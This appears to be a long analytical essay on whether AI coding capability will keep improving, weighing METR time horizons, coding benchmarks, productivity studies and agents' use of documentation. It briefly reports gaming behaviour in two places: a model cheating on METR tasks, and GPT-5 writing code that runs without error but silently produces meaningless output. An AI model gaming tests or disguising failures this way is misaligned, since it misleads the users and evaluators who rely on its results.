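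METR's March analysis shows how much a strong model's estimated time horizon can depend on choices that have little to do with long tasks. Changing every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. The few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. Using other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a handful of them.

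These corrections greatly change the estimate of what Opus 4.6 can do, but they matter less for whether progress will stall. Even if the true horizon was 7 hours, it had still grown sevenfold in a year, and errors that affect every strong model in the same direction partly cancel in comparisons between those models. METR (2026), a note on the method's limitations by one of the original paper's main authors, says that many people overstate the precision of the measurements but that he still believes in the core results.

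By May 2026 METR had too few long tasks to measure the newest models reliably. It added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. The next model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated on some tasks. METR reported in June that the model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if the cheating runs were left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The lowest would put the model slightly behind Opus 4.6, and the highest more than 20 times ahead. In the summer of 2026, nobody could tell from this series alone whether progress had stopped or sped up.

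METR has since published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. It also added tasks that require judgement, on which the models did worse. For instance, when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The newest evidence therefore points to continued growth on tasks where a program can check the answer, which covers much of coding, but gives less reason to expect it on other tasks.

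### Why 50%, and what a stricter bar changes

Critics of the time horizon often object that a 50% success rate is a lenient bar, since an employee who failed half of all assignments would not keep the job. The 50% figure also doesn't show whether an agent fails unpredictably or consistently fails particular tasks. METR found that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer who learned which tasks belonged to which group would find the agent far more dependable than the average suggests.

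Requiring a higher success rate lowers a model's time horizon much more than it changes how fast the horizon grows. METR reports very similar growth for the 50% and 80% horizons and expects the same at higher success rates, which it can't measure without many more very short tasks. If Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon ten times its 80% horizon, the 80% horizon is 3.3 doublings behind, or about 13 months if horizons double every four months. A user who needs 80% reliability would have to wait that much longer for a given task length, but would see much the same growth over two years.

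### Whether the curve could be about to bend

Exponential growth always ends, and growth towards a ceiling looks exponential at first. Suppose a model's horizon is one hour today and begins by doubling every four months, but some obstacle imposes a ceiling. In a logistic S-curve, growth slows in proportion to how much of the distance to the ceiling is used up. Four such futures look like this:

| Ceiling | After one year | After two years | After three years |
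|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 hours | 64 hours | 512 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 7.9 hours | 60 hours | 339 hours |
| 100 hours | 7.5 hours | 39 hours | 84 hours |
| 30 hours | 6.5 hours | 21 hours | 28 hours |

After one year, the horizons in the four futures range from 6.5 to 8 hours. METR's uncertainty is often a factor of two in both directions, so its measurements could not distinguish them. Two years later, the highest horizon is 18 times the lowest. A long run of doublings is therefore weak evidence against a ceiling in the next two years. METR chose not to fit an S-curve for a related reason. It says that with data only from the left side of the curve, tiny changes in the measurements produce very different ceilings.

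The same table limits what a sceptic can claim. The early part of the curve contains almost no information about the ceiling, so it can't support a prediction of a ceiling at 30 hours any better than one at 1,000. The sceptic needs a reason from outside the data, such as the rising cost of reinforcement learning, and that reason has to imply a date for the slowdown. A slowdown should also be visible early, because doubling times lengthen as the ceiling comes closer, but up to early 2026 they were getting shorter.

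### Other yardsticks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general index from Epoch AI, offers a partial check on the horizons. It combines results from many tests into one score, so it can keep rising after models have mastered any single test. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at about 126, GPT-5 at 150 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 167. Scores rose by about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra.

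Naam passes on a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has measured, each doubling of the 80% horizon went with a gain of about five ECI points. At 16 points a year, the horizon would double a little over three times a year, or once every 3.8 months. This agrees with METR's recent trend, but the agreement is weak evidence because the rule comes from METR's own data. The ECI does, however, continue to September 2026, after METR's old tasks stopped giving usable measurements, and it shows no slowdown in that later period. Because the index covers much more than code, gains elsewhere could hide a stall in coding.

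Scores on tests made only of coding tasks have also risen, though each test covers a shorter period. The standard was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug fixes in Python projects, until the leading models approached the maximum score. Developers then moved to SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in four languages. According to OpenAI, the best score on that test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

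Part of such a rise can come from the harness. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* tested many models in one plain harness that offers only a command line. GPT-5.4 solved 50.5% of the tasks in that harness and 54.7% in OpenAI's own, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. For the older GPT-5, the gap between the two harnesses was 25 points. Even if a harness accounted for 25 points of the 57-point rise, 32 would remain. Scores also rose between models when the harness stayed the same. In the plain harness, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 51.4%, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, solved 56.7%.

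Scores on SWE-bench Pro have reached 80%, which leaves limited room for improvement, and some tests of this kind also contain flawed or leaked problems. Several harder successors now exist. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the company Cognition released in June 2026. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects built its 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. For each task, they listed the faults that would make them reject a change. Any one of these faults reduces the score to zero, however well the rest of the code works.

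Claude Opus 4.8 led at the release with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50. One published example shows how strict the standard is. The task was to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the rest the old way. A user would see identical output, but the change would break if someone later altered where warnings go, so it fails under the maintainers' rules.

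Low scores on a new test are weak evidence of a limit, because designers look for tasks that current models fail. They do leave room for later models to show improvement. Tracking that improvement takes some care, because scores from different versions of a test don't belong on the same trend line. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's public leaderboard has already moved to version 2.0. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes another successor, from September 2026, which has 34 tasks and allows an agent up to 20 hours on each. One task is to rewrite Git, the program most developers use to track changes to their code, in the language Zig.

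The way coding tests have replaced one another is modest evidence that AI coding will continue to improve. Each test left plenty of room for higher scores when people adopted it, and scores on at least the last two rose quickly. Nobody can add up the gains across tests, however, because a point on SWE-bench Pro and a point on FrontierCode measure different things.

### AI that speeds up its own development

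The boldest argument for continued improvement is that AI systems now help build their successors. If better models make research faster, progress could continue at the same pace or speed up even as each further step gets harder.

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, using ratings made by its own models, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction.

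The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure its contribution to research progress. Kwa, writing for himself and with some METR colleagues disagreeing, examines what a rise in Anthropic's code output implies about its research. Any part of the work that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole can go. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time, and the rest goes to choosing experiments, waiting for them and interpreting the results, even instant code would at most double output, unless researchers found a way to get by with less of the other work.

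METR tried to measure the effect on progress directly by examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI. METR thought a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted.

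If METR is right, a stall at Anthropic within a year or two looks very unlikely. But outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Staff who used the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the index grew only about twice as fast. Either the ratings are inflated, other parts of the work hold research back, or both. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and question framing.

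The evidence for a speed-up also depends on models that the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, TheZvi accepts METR's conclusion but concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise an unchanged rate. Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading hard to defend. For developers who have to wait for a release, an unchanged rate is therefore the safer assumption, and it would still bring large gains.

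Ramez Naam, a futurist who expects AI to keep improving rapidly, has made the most detailed reply to the feedback argument. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop from better AI to faster research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He relies partly on OpenAI's first figures for its researchers' real tasks, covering January to July 2026, which he reads as a flat line. He argues that the line should curve upwards if AI were speeding up its own development.

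In November OpenAI published a longer series, based on a revised method, that does rise. In October OpenAI's agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. If the mix of tasks stayed the same, the length of task they could handle at the same success rate more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend.

Naam's later essay no longer argues that progress is flat, and instead makes a claim about its level and speed. He estimates that the agents' time horizon on real tasks, at 80% success, is about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and about nine minutes inside Google. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR horizons are 33 and 41 times higher. METR's contractors work without background knowledge, which might explain a tenfold gap but hardly one this large.

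This is good evidence against the top row of the projections above, at least as a description of everyday work. A constant 33-fold gap would delay the projected progress by only five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month pace, but Naam thinks the gap is widening because growth at OpenAI was slow from June to October. Four months of data from one company, at a success level where small changes in the fit matter a lot, are too little to show whether he is right. Continued improvement also doesn't depend on the feedback loop, since the horizon grew steadily for years before AI wrote much code.

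### What followed earlier claims of a plateau

The belief that large models were levelling off spread in Silicon Valley in November 2024. Three months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a horizon of one hour. By November 2025, Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours.

Newport's August 2025 forecast that no more large leaps would come was no more accurate. GPT-5, the model that had disappointed him, had a time horizon of about three and a half hours on METR's January estimate. Opus 4.6 more than tripled that within six months, and Mythos Preview's lower bound of 16 hours is more than four times GPT-5's estimate. The leading score on the broader ECI rose 17 points in the 13 months after GPT-5's release.

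Two failed predictions of a plateau are a small sample, and the next one could be right. People remember the early predictions that failed because no correct one has come yet.

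## The case that test scores rise while useful work does not

People who hold the third view expect models to keep doing better on tests but most developers to notice little improvement, because delivering software depends on a great deal that the tests leave out. If they are right, a company planning its next two years could ignore the time-horizon charts even if the charts are accurate.

In August 2025, Gary Marcus told Newport that he didn't hear many companies say the models of 2025 were much more useful to them than those of 2024, although the newer models scored higher on tests. The argument behind this claim predates language models.

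### Brooks's arithmetic

In his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, the software engineer Fred Brooks divided the difficulty of programming into an essential part, which is deciding exactly what a program should do, designing it and testing that design, and an accidental part, which is expressing the design in a programming language. He pointed out that eliminating the accidental part would raise productivity tenfold only if it had been at least nine-tenths of the work.

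If writing code is a fraction f of the work and a tool makes it s times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. If writing code takes no time, the whole job becomes 1/(1 − f) times faster.

| Share of work that is coding | Coding twice as fast | Coding ten times as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sixth | 1.09 times | 1.18 times | 1.2 times |
| One-half | 1.33 times | 1.82 times | 2 times |
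| Nine-tenths | 1.82 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |

The top row uses a figure from Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month*, which advises managers to set aside five-sixths of a schedule for work other than coding. If an agent has already made coding ten times faster, further coding speedups can make the developer at most another 2% faster overall.

In *Let's talk about LLMs* (April 2026), the web programmer James Bennett applies this argument to coding models. He says he spends most of his time finding out what people want, splitting up the work, testing prototypes and reviewing. He also quotes an example from the chief executive of Tailscale, a networking company, in which Claude writes in three minutes code that used to take 30, but a colleague still takes five hours to review it. The total time falls by 8%, from 330 minutes to 303.

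Bennett backs this up with two industry reports that supporters of AI coding often send him. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, found that AI adoption raised both throughput and instability, meaning more releases needed urgent repair. CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for other companies, reported in 2026 that most teams saw little or no increase in throughput. It also found that 70.8% of attempts to add changes to a project's main code succeeded, the lowest rate in over five years.

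The usual reply is that these reports describe older models. Bennett answers that enthusiasts have said this about every generation, so nobody should believe them now. His complaint about the enthusiasts is fair, but it isn't evidence about whether the newer models are better.

The only disputable part of Brooks's formula is the value of f, the share of work that AI can take over. Bennett sets it at one-sixth, Brooks's figure for the share spent typing code, but current agents also read unfamiliar code, run tests, track down faults and review other people's changes. If they could take over half of the remaining five-sixths too, f would be seven-twelfths and the maximum speedup would be 2.4 times instead of 1.2. Because f depends partly on what the models can do, holding it fixed for two years assumes much of the forecast's conclusion.

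### Whether passing code is usable code

Jamie Twiss, who runs a company that makes risk models for lenders, worries about a different gap between scores and usefulness. In January 2026, he described a small test in IEEE Spectrum. He wrote a few lines of Python that tried to add 1 to a column that didn't exist in the data table. He sent the resulting error message to nine versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, and asked for corrected code without commentary. No correct fix existed, so a helpful answer would have pointed out the missing column. GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 mostly did that or something close to it. GPT-5 used the row number in place of the missing column, so the program ran without an error but produced meaningless results. Twiss suspects that companies have trained models on whether users accept their code, which rewards code that appears to work.

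His test consisted of ten runs of one prompt about an artificial problem, which is too little to show that newer models are less useful for coding in general. The instruction to leave out commentary also discouraged the best answer. The models had no access to the data, whereas a coding agent could open the file and see which columns it had. The failure is still serious, because users may not notice it.

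The best evidence on whether agents' code is usable comes from people who had to decide whether they would accept it. On most open-source projects, a contributor submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes, and the project's maintainers either merge it into the main code or ask for revisions. SWE-bench Verified replaces their judgement with automated tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR paid four active maintainers of three projects to review 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

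The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR scored the models relative to that figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, and their acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores. Some of the rejected patches broke other code or didn't fix the problem, and others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

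METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and try again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style.

For the question of a stall, the trend in the gap matters more than its size. If maintainers always accepted half of the patches that passed, the amount of usable work would double whenever the test score doubled. The third view holds only if the gap is widening, and METR has only weak evidence of that. Acceptance gained about 9.6 points a year less than test scores did, with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is too uncertain to be evidence of widening. The step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly an improvement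 in code quality, and a test that checks only whether code works would have missed much of it.

The tests are also flawed. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that would reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. Epoch AI had estimated that 5 to 10% of the problems were flawed. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data.

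Bad tests lower scores, while contamination raises them. If scores level off near the top of such a test, the remaining bad problems may be the cause, and if scores rise, part of the gain may come from memorized solutions. Neither pattern is much help in judging how well a model would handle a new customer's code. This is a good reason to prefer newer tests, but it doesn't suggest that progress will stall.

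### Code that has to keep changing

Most coding tests end when the agent finishes its task, but code in real projects needs further changes. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 36 problems divided into 196 steps. At each step, the agent receives new requirements and has to extend its earlier code with no record of the earlier conversation.

In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python files. Later steps add JavaScript and C++, then searches by the structure of the code, then automatic corrections, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into every part of its first version will have to undo them at the second step and again at the fifth. The agent never sees the tests. The requirements describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal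 design and has to deal with its own design mistakes in later steps.

Orlanski and colleagues score each step in three ways:

- Under the strict rule, the program must pass every test for this step and all earlier ones.
- Under the isolated rule, it must pass every test for the new requirements.
- Under the core rule, it must pass the tests for behaviour that the requirements explicitly state or show.

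None of the 15 models in the paper completed all the steps of any problem. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard for the same test, had added newer models by November 2026.

| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 17.3% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 21.9% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% |
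| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% |

The strict column is the sceptics' strongest evidence. GPT-6 Astra, which came out about ten months after Opus 4.5, passes 32 of the 196 steps, or about one in six. That is only three more than GPT-5.5.

However, the strict score is slow to respond to improvement when it is low. Suppose a problem has five steps and an agent gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. A single mistake spoils all the later steps. At a probability of 30% per step, the agent passes 9% of steps under the strict rule. At 50% it passes 19%, and at 80% it passes 54%. Real mistakes aren't independent, but the pattern should be similar, with small gains at first and much larger ones later. The isolated score doesn't have this problem, and it rose by about ten points between GPT-5.2 Codex and Astra. Cost improved as well. Opus 4.5 cost $2.53 per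 step, and the run of Opus 5.5 in the table beat it on all three rules for $0.99. (The runs used different effort settings and harness versions, so not every difference comes from the model.)

Orlanski and colleagues also measured whether the code became harder to work with. They weight each function by its length and the number of separate paths through it, and define erosion as the share of the program's total weight in functions with more than ten paths. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of the human projects. In a typical case, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to a program's main function until it grew from 38 lines to 240, with nearly identical code for each of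 seven options.

Agents told to avoid such habits wrote cleaner code at first, but in most cases it then deteriorated about as fast as it did without the instructions. The instructions also cut GPT-5.5's strict score from 14.8% to 9.2%. Later models may be better at this. Astra's best run on the leaderboard has a verbosity of 0.16, slightly below the human average, but its erosion is still 0.56. The leaderboard also mixes runs with different instructions.

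No reviewer or customer affects an agent's score on SlopCodeBench, so it is better evidence of a limit in the models than anything else in this section. But nobody has reported how many steps a human developer would pass, which is a large gap. The hidden tests include cases that the requirements don't spell out, and a developer who was unsure about one would normally ask somebody. With that reservation, the results suggest that agents still design software poorly when they have to keep building on their own design, and that they are improving at this more slowly than at self-contained tasks.

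### Whether developers work faster

In early 2025 METR tested how AI affects programming speed. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

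The 19% figure describes tools that are now well over a year old, so it doesn't measure current ones. The finding about self-assessment is more lasting. It gives good reason to doubt programmers who say AI has transformed their work. It also weakens Marcus's point, since he relies on what companies say about how useful their models are.

METR (2026) tried to repeat the measurement from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first study were 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 new recruits were 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero, and METR doesn't trust either estimate.

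The study ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study in case METR assigned them to the group without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total from 40 hours to 20. If the developer withholds the 20-hour task, the study records a saving of only 10%.

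METR had also lowered its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR concludes that AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much. The study therefore confirms neither side's view. The refusals suggest that developers had noticed a change, though the first trial showed that people can value a tool that slows them down.

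### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one software company over 28 months. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. The company put no limit on what they could spend on AI tools.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Some of that rise may have had causes other than AI, so He et al. also compared each developer with coworkers whose use of AI did not change in the same month, which gave their preferred estimate of a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 1.14 and 1.18 times, and neither result is firmly distinguishable from no effect. He et al. argue that these methods understate a gain that builds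 up with use.

The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance. But nobody measured the value of the extra code.

Reviewing became the bottleneck, much as Bennett would have predicted. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from 39%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

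Within a year, the company in the study had automated a good part of its code review. This counts against Brooks's arithmetic and against Bennett's assumption that review is a fixed amount of work that code generation can't reduce. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat, which makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. He et al. warn that this measure misses many defects and doesn't show whether the code will be hard to maintain. SlopCodeBench gives some reason to expect that it will be.

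The gain also depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be chance. The gain may have been smaller in older projects because the models struggle with large codebases full of unwritten rules. It could equally be because much of that code was written in an older programming language.

He and colleagues call their results an upper bound, since few companies are as keen on AI or willing to spend as much on it. The company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Still, merged pull requests are work that somebody wanted, and they increased a great deal at this company, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that gains show up only on tests. This doesn't prove that better models caused the increase, because developers were also learning to use the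 tools more as each new model arrived. When He and colleagues tested for the effect of an invented model release in August 2025, the apparent effect was as large as those of the real releases.

Reviewers elsewhere also seem to be paying less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. By the end of the period, at least 17% contained traceable AI-written code. Among the most heavily automated contributors, fewer than 30% of pull requests had a formal review by another person, compared with about 80% of those without detectable AI. Human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request, including those with no sign of AI. If the third view is right that review is a bottleneck, many projects are responding by reviewing less.

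### From code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined what happens after developers write the code. They studied more than 100,000 users of GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and compared people who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools combined, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, they found these increases:

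| What they counted | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

So a 180% rise in commits came with a 30% rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a more general version of Brooks's argument. In their model each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If that earlier output grows by a factor A while the human effort stays the same, the stage's own output grows by a factor of:

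[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly the stage depends on the one before it, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is one-half (a value chosen here for illustration), doubling the supply of code raises the next stage's output by 21%. A tenfold increase raises it by 26%, and so does an unlimited supply. Most of the benefit comes from the first doubling, so developers who already have fast code generation would gain very little from a faster version.

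In their own model, better AI could also get past this limit. A gain made closer to release has fewer human stages left to pass through, so an agent that prepares whole pull requests should help more than one that only speeds up typing. Better code also needs less review. Both effects depend on how capable the AI is.

Demirer and colleagues looked separately at people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The increase in their commits shrank and then settled while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were the newest models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. Gains are largest at the commit stage, so this doesn't show that releases rose as well. But it does suggest that people who already had an agent benefited from a better model, which is unexpected under the strongest version of the third view.

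The last bottleneck is demand. New apps have become more common on the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores since mid-2025. Yet the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of those stores, or on the software site SourceForge, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are bad or people haven't found them. People also have limited time to spend on apps, and if that is the bottleneck, even a perfect coding agent would leave total use unchanged. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for themselves, which can be valuable with only a dozen users.

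### Why a bottleneck elsewhere doesn't reveal a ceiling

Much of this evidence supports the third view as a description of the past two years, in which companies produced far more code but only modestly more finished software. It does not support that view as a forecast that models will stop improving, because a bottleneck outside the model would produce the same result whether or not the model improved. In the top row of the Brooks table, a team whose agent makes coding ten times faster delivers at 1.18 times its old speed. Even if the agent became infinitely fast, that figure would rise only to 1.2, a difference too small for a survey of delivery times to detect.

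By the same reasoning, optimists can't assume that a longer time horizon will bring a proportional increase in finished software. The release figures suggest that the increase would be much smaller.

How much a bottleneck matters also depends on the job. Brooks's five-sixths includes the time spent working out what to build, and Demirer and colleagues' last stage includes finding users. A company moving a working React application to another framework already has users, and the old application shows most of what the new one should do. Someone still has to review the result, but writing and checking code make up a much larger share of a port than of a new product, so better models should help more with ports than the figures for software as a whole suggest.

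## Whether a model can learn a new framework from its documentation

An agent can port an application to a framework released last month only if it can write good code in that framework. This is the first question on which the three views disagree. If models write well only in frameworks that appeared thousands of times in their training data, developers will have to wait for later models before agents can use a new one, and a stall could make that wait very long. Agents that can work from a manual could use the framework as soon as its manual is published. People who distrust test scores might expect something in between, where the agent reads the manual and builds a working page, but in a style that no experienced user of the framework would accept.

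### Two routes into a model

Training adjusts a model's parameters slightly with every example, so thousands of React components leave it with a lasting tendency to write React in a certain way. The user doesn't have to supply anything, but training can't include material published after the cutoff. Documentation placed in the context window also affects what the model writes, and does so immediately. However, the effect ends with the session, and the documentation takes up room that the agent also needs for the application's code.

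A model that relies only on its training can write outdated code. In AI Focus, Kinlan describes a Chrome extension of his in which Claude wrote `self.ai.languageModel` where Chrome now expected `LanguageModel.create()`. He concludes, "If it's not in the LLM training data, it doesn't exist", at least until the next round of training. But he doesn't mention giving Claude the current documentation, so his example shows that Claude's knowledge was old but leaves open whether Claude could have used newer information. He seems to allow for this, since he wonders how long models will take to write code for Remix 3, a new framework, without a specific request or documentation in the context.

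When an interface has changed, the documentation describes the new call, while the training data are full of the old one. In *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026), documentation made models much more likely to adopt the new interface, but their code often still failed to run. Some models left out the new function or kept using the old one. More than half of the programs that failed when run used a function incorrectly, for instance with the wrong parameters. Prompting a model to reflect on its own answer helped.

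*That's Deprecated!* (2025) found that models relied more on what they had learned in training when the task was easier and when the model was larger, so bigger models may not solve the problem. This trend was found in 2025 models and may not hold for much later ones. Agents also notice many of these mistakes, because calling a function that no longer exists usually produces an error, but they get no such signal from an outdated function that still works.

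### Getting the right page to the agent

Framework makers and tool vendors supply documentation in several ways.

- **A plain-text edition.** Many sites publish their documentation without menus or layout, often at an address that ends in llms.txt. Somebody has to fetch it, and the full text can fill much of the context window.
- **Search.** The harness looks for passages that match the task and adds the best matches to the context. They may be the wrong passages.
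- **A documentation server.** The agent can request individual pages from a program, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It has to decide to ask.
- **An instruction file.** The harness gives the model a file from the repository, often called AGENTS.md, at every step. The agent can't overlook it, but it has to be short.

Even when the right page is in the context, the model may write what it learned in training instead.

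Vercel, the company behind Next.js, measured how often agents ignore documentation available to them. Its *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes tests on Next.js 16 features missing from the models' training data, such as a new way to mark pages for caching. Some tests provided the documentation as a skill, a package of instructions and documentation that an agent can open when it judges that it needs help. Egan (2026), in *News Cache (2026-02-02)*, lists the results among Vercel's news for late January 2026.

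| Documentation available to the agent | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| A skill | 53% |
| A skill, with an instruction to use it | 79% |
| An index in AGENTS.md | 100% |

In 56% of cases, the agent never opened the skill. An explicit instruction brought usage above 95%, but the results depended on its wording. On the caching task, the agent wrote the page correctly whether it was told to open the skill first or explore the project first, but it missed a necessary change to the project's configuration when told to open the skill first. The index that produced the perfect score was only 8 kilobytes. It listed where to find each page of documentation in the project and included an instruction to prefer those pages to the agent's training.

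Vercel sells hosting and tools for Next.js, so it benefits if people believe that agents can use its newest features. It doesn't name the models or say how many tasks it used. The published pass rates are all consistent with 19 tasks. If there were 19, an agent with a true success rate of 85% would pass all of them about one time in twenty, but the jump from 53% is still too large to be luck. The more important limitation is that Next.js builds on React, and the agents already knew the framework apart from roughly a dozen new features. Learning those is much easier than learning a new framework.

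Next.js has since made the instruction file automatic. According to the Next.js notes on version 16.3, the development server adds a block to AGENTS.md when it detects a coding agent, and Vercel is retiring its earlier knowledge skills. The block, reproduced in the Next.js documentation, includes a warning that interfaces "may all differ from your training data" and an instruction to read the relevant guide, which comes with the framework, before writing any code. Any framework's makers could do the same without an AI company's cooperation. Kinlan's 12-to-18-month delay would then matter much less for developers who have already chosen the framework, but this wouldn't help a framework that nobody asks for.

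Most coding tests would miss the problem Vercel found. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) points out that no benchmark rewards work with documentation, so evidence about how agents use it has to come from watching them. In the sessions it covers, agents wrote documentation 0.87 times as often as they consulted it.

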